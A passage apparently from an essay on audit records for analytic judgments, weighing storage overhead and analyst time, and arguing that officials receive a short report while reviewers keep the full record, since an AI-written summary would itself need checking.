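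Computing overhead is a weaker objection. The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, or roughly 51 megabytes for 100,000 events. Saved videos and web pages take far more space, but agencies should be keeping those anyway. The larger burden is analysts' time. An analyst who took a minute to explain each of 60 decisions a day would spend an hour on the log. Analysts who know that officials will read every note may also stop writing down the doubts that make the record valuable.

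The officials also have little time, and with a relief train waiting they need a short report with the advice to call the railway's engineers. A chat system could summarise the record for them, but its summary would be more model output, and the train would have to wait while someone checked it against the record. It makes more sense to give officials the report and keep the record to support it. Reviewers and inspectors would have access to the record, and the agency would use it to score its judgments. Officials who doubt a sentence in the report could ask to see the entries behind it, minus anything they aren't cleared to see.
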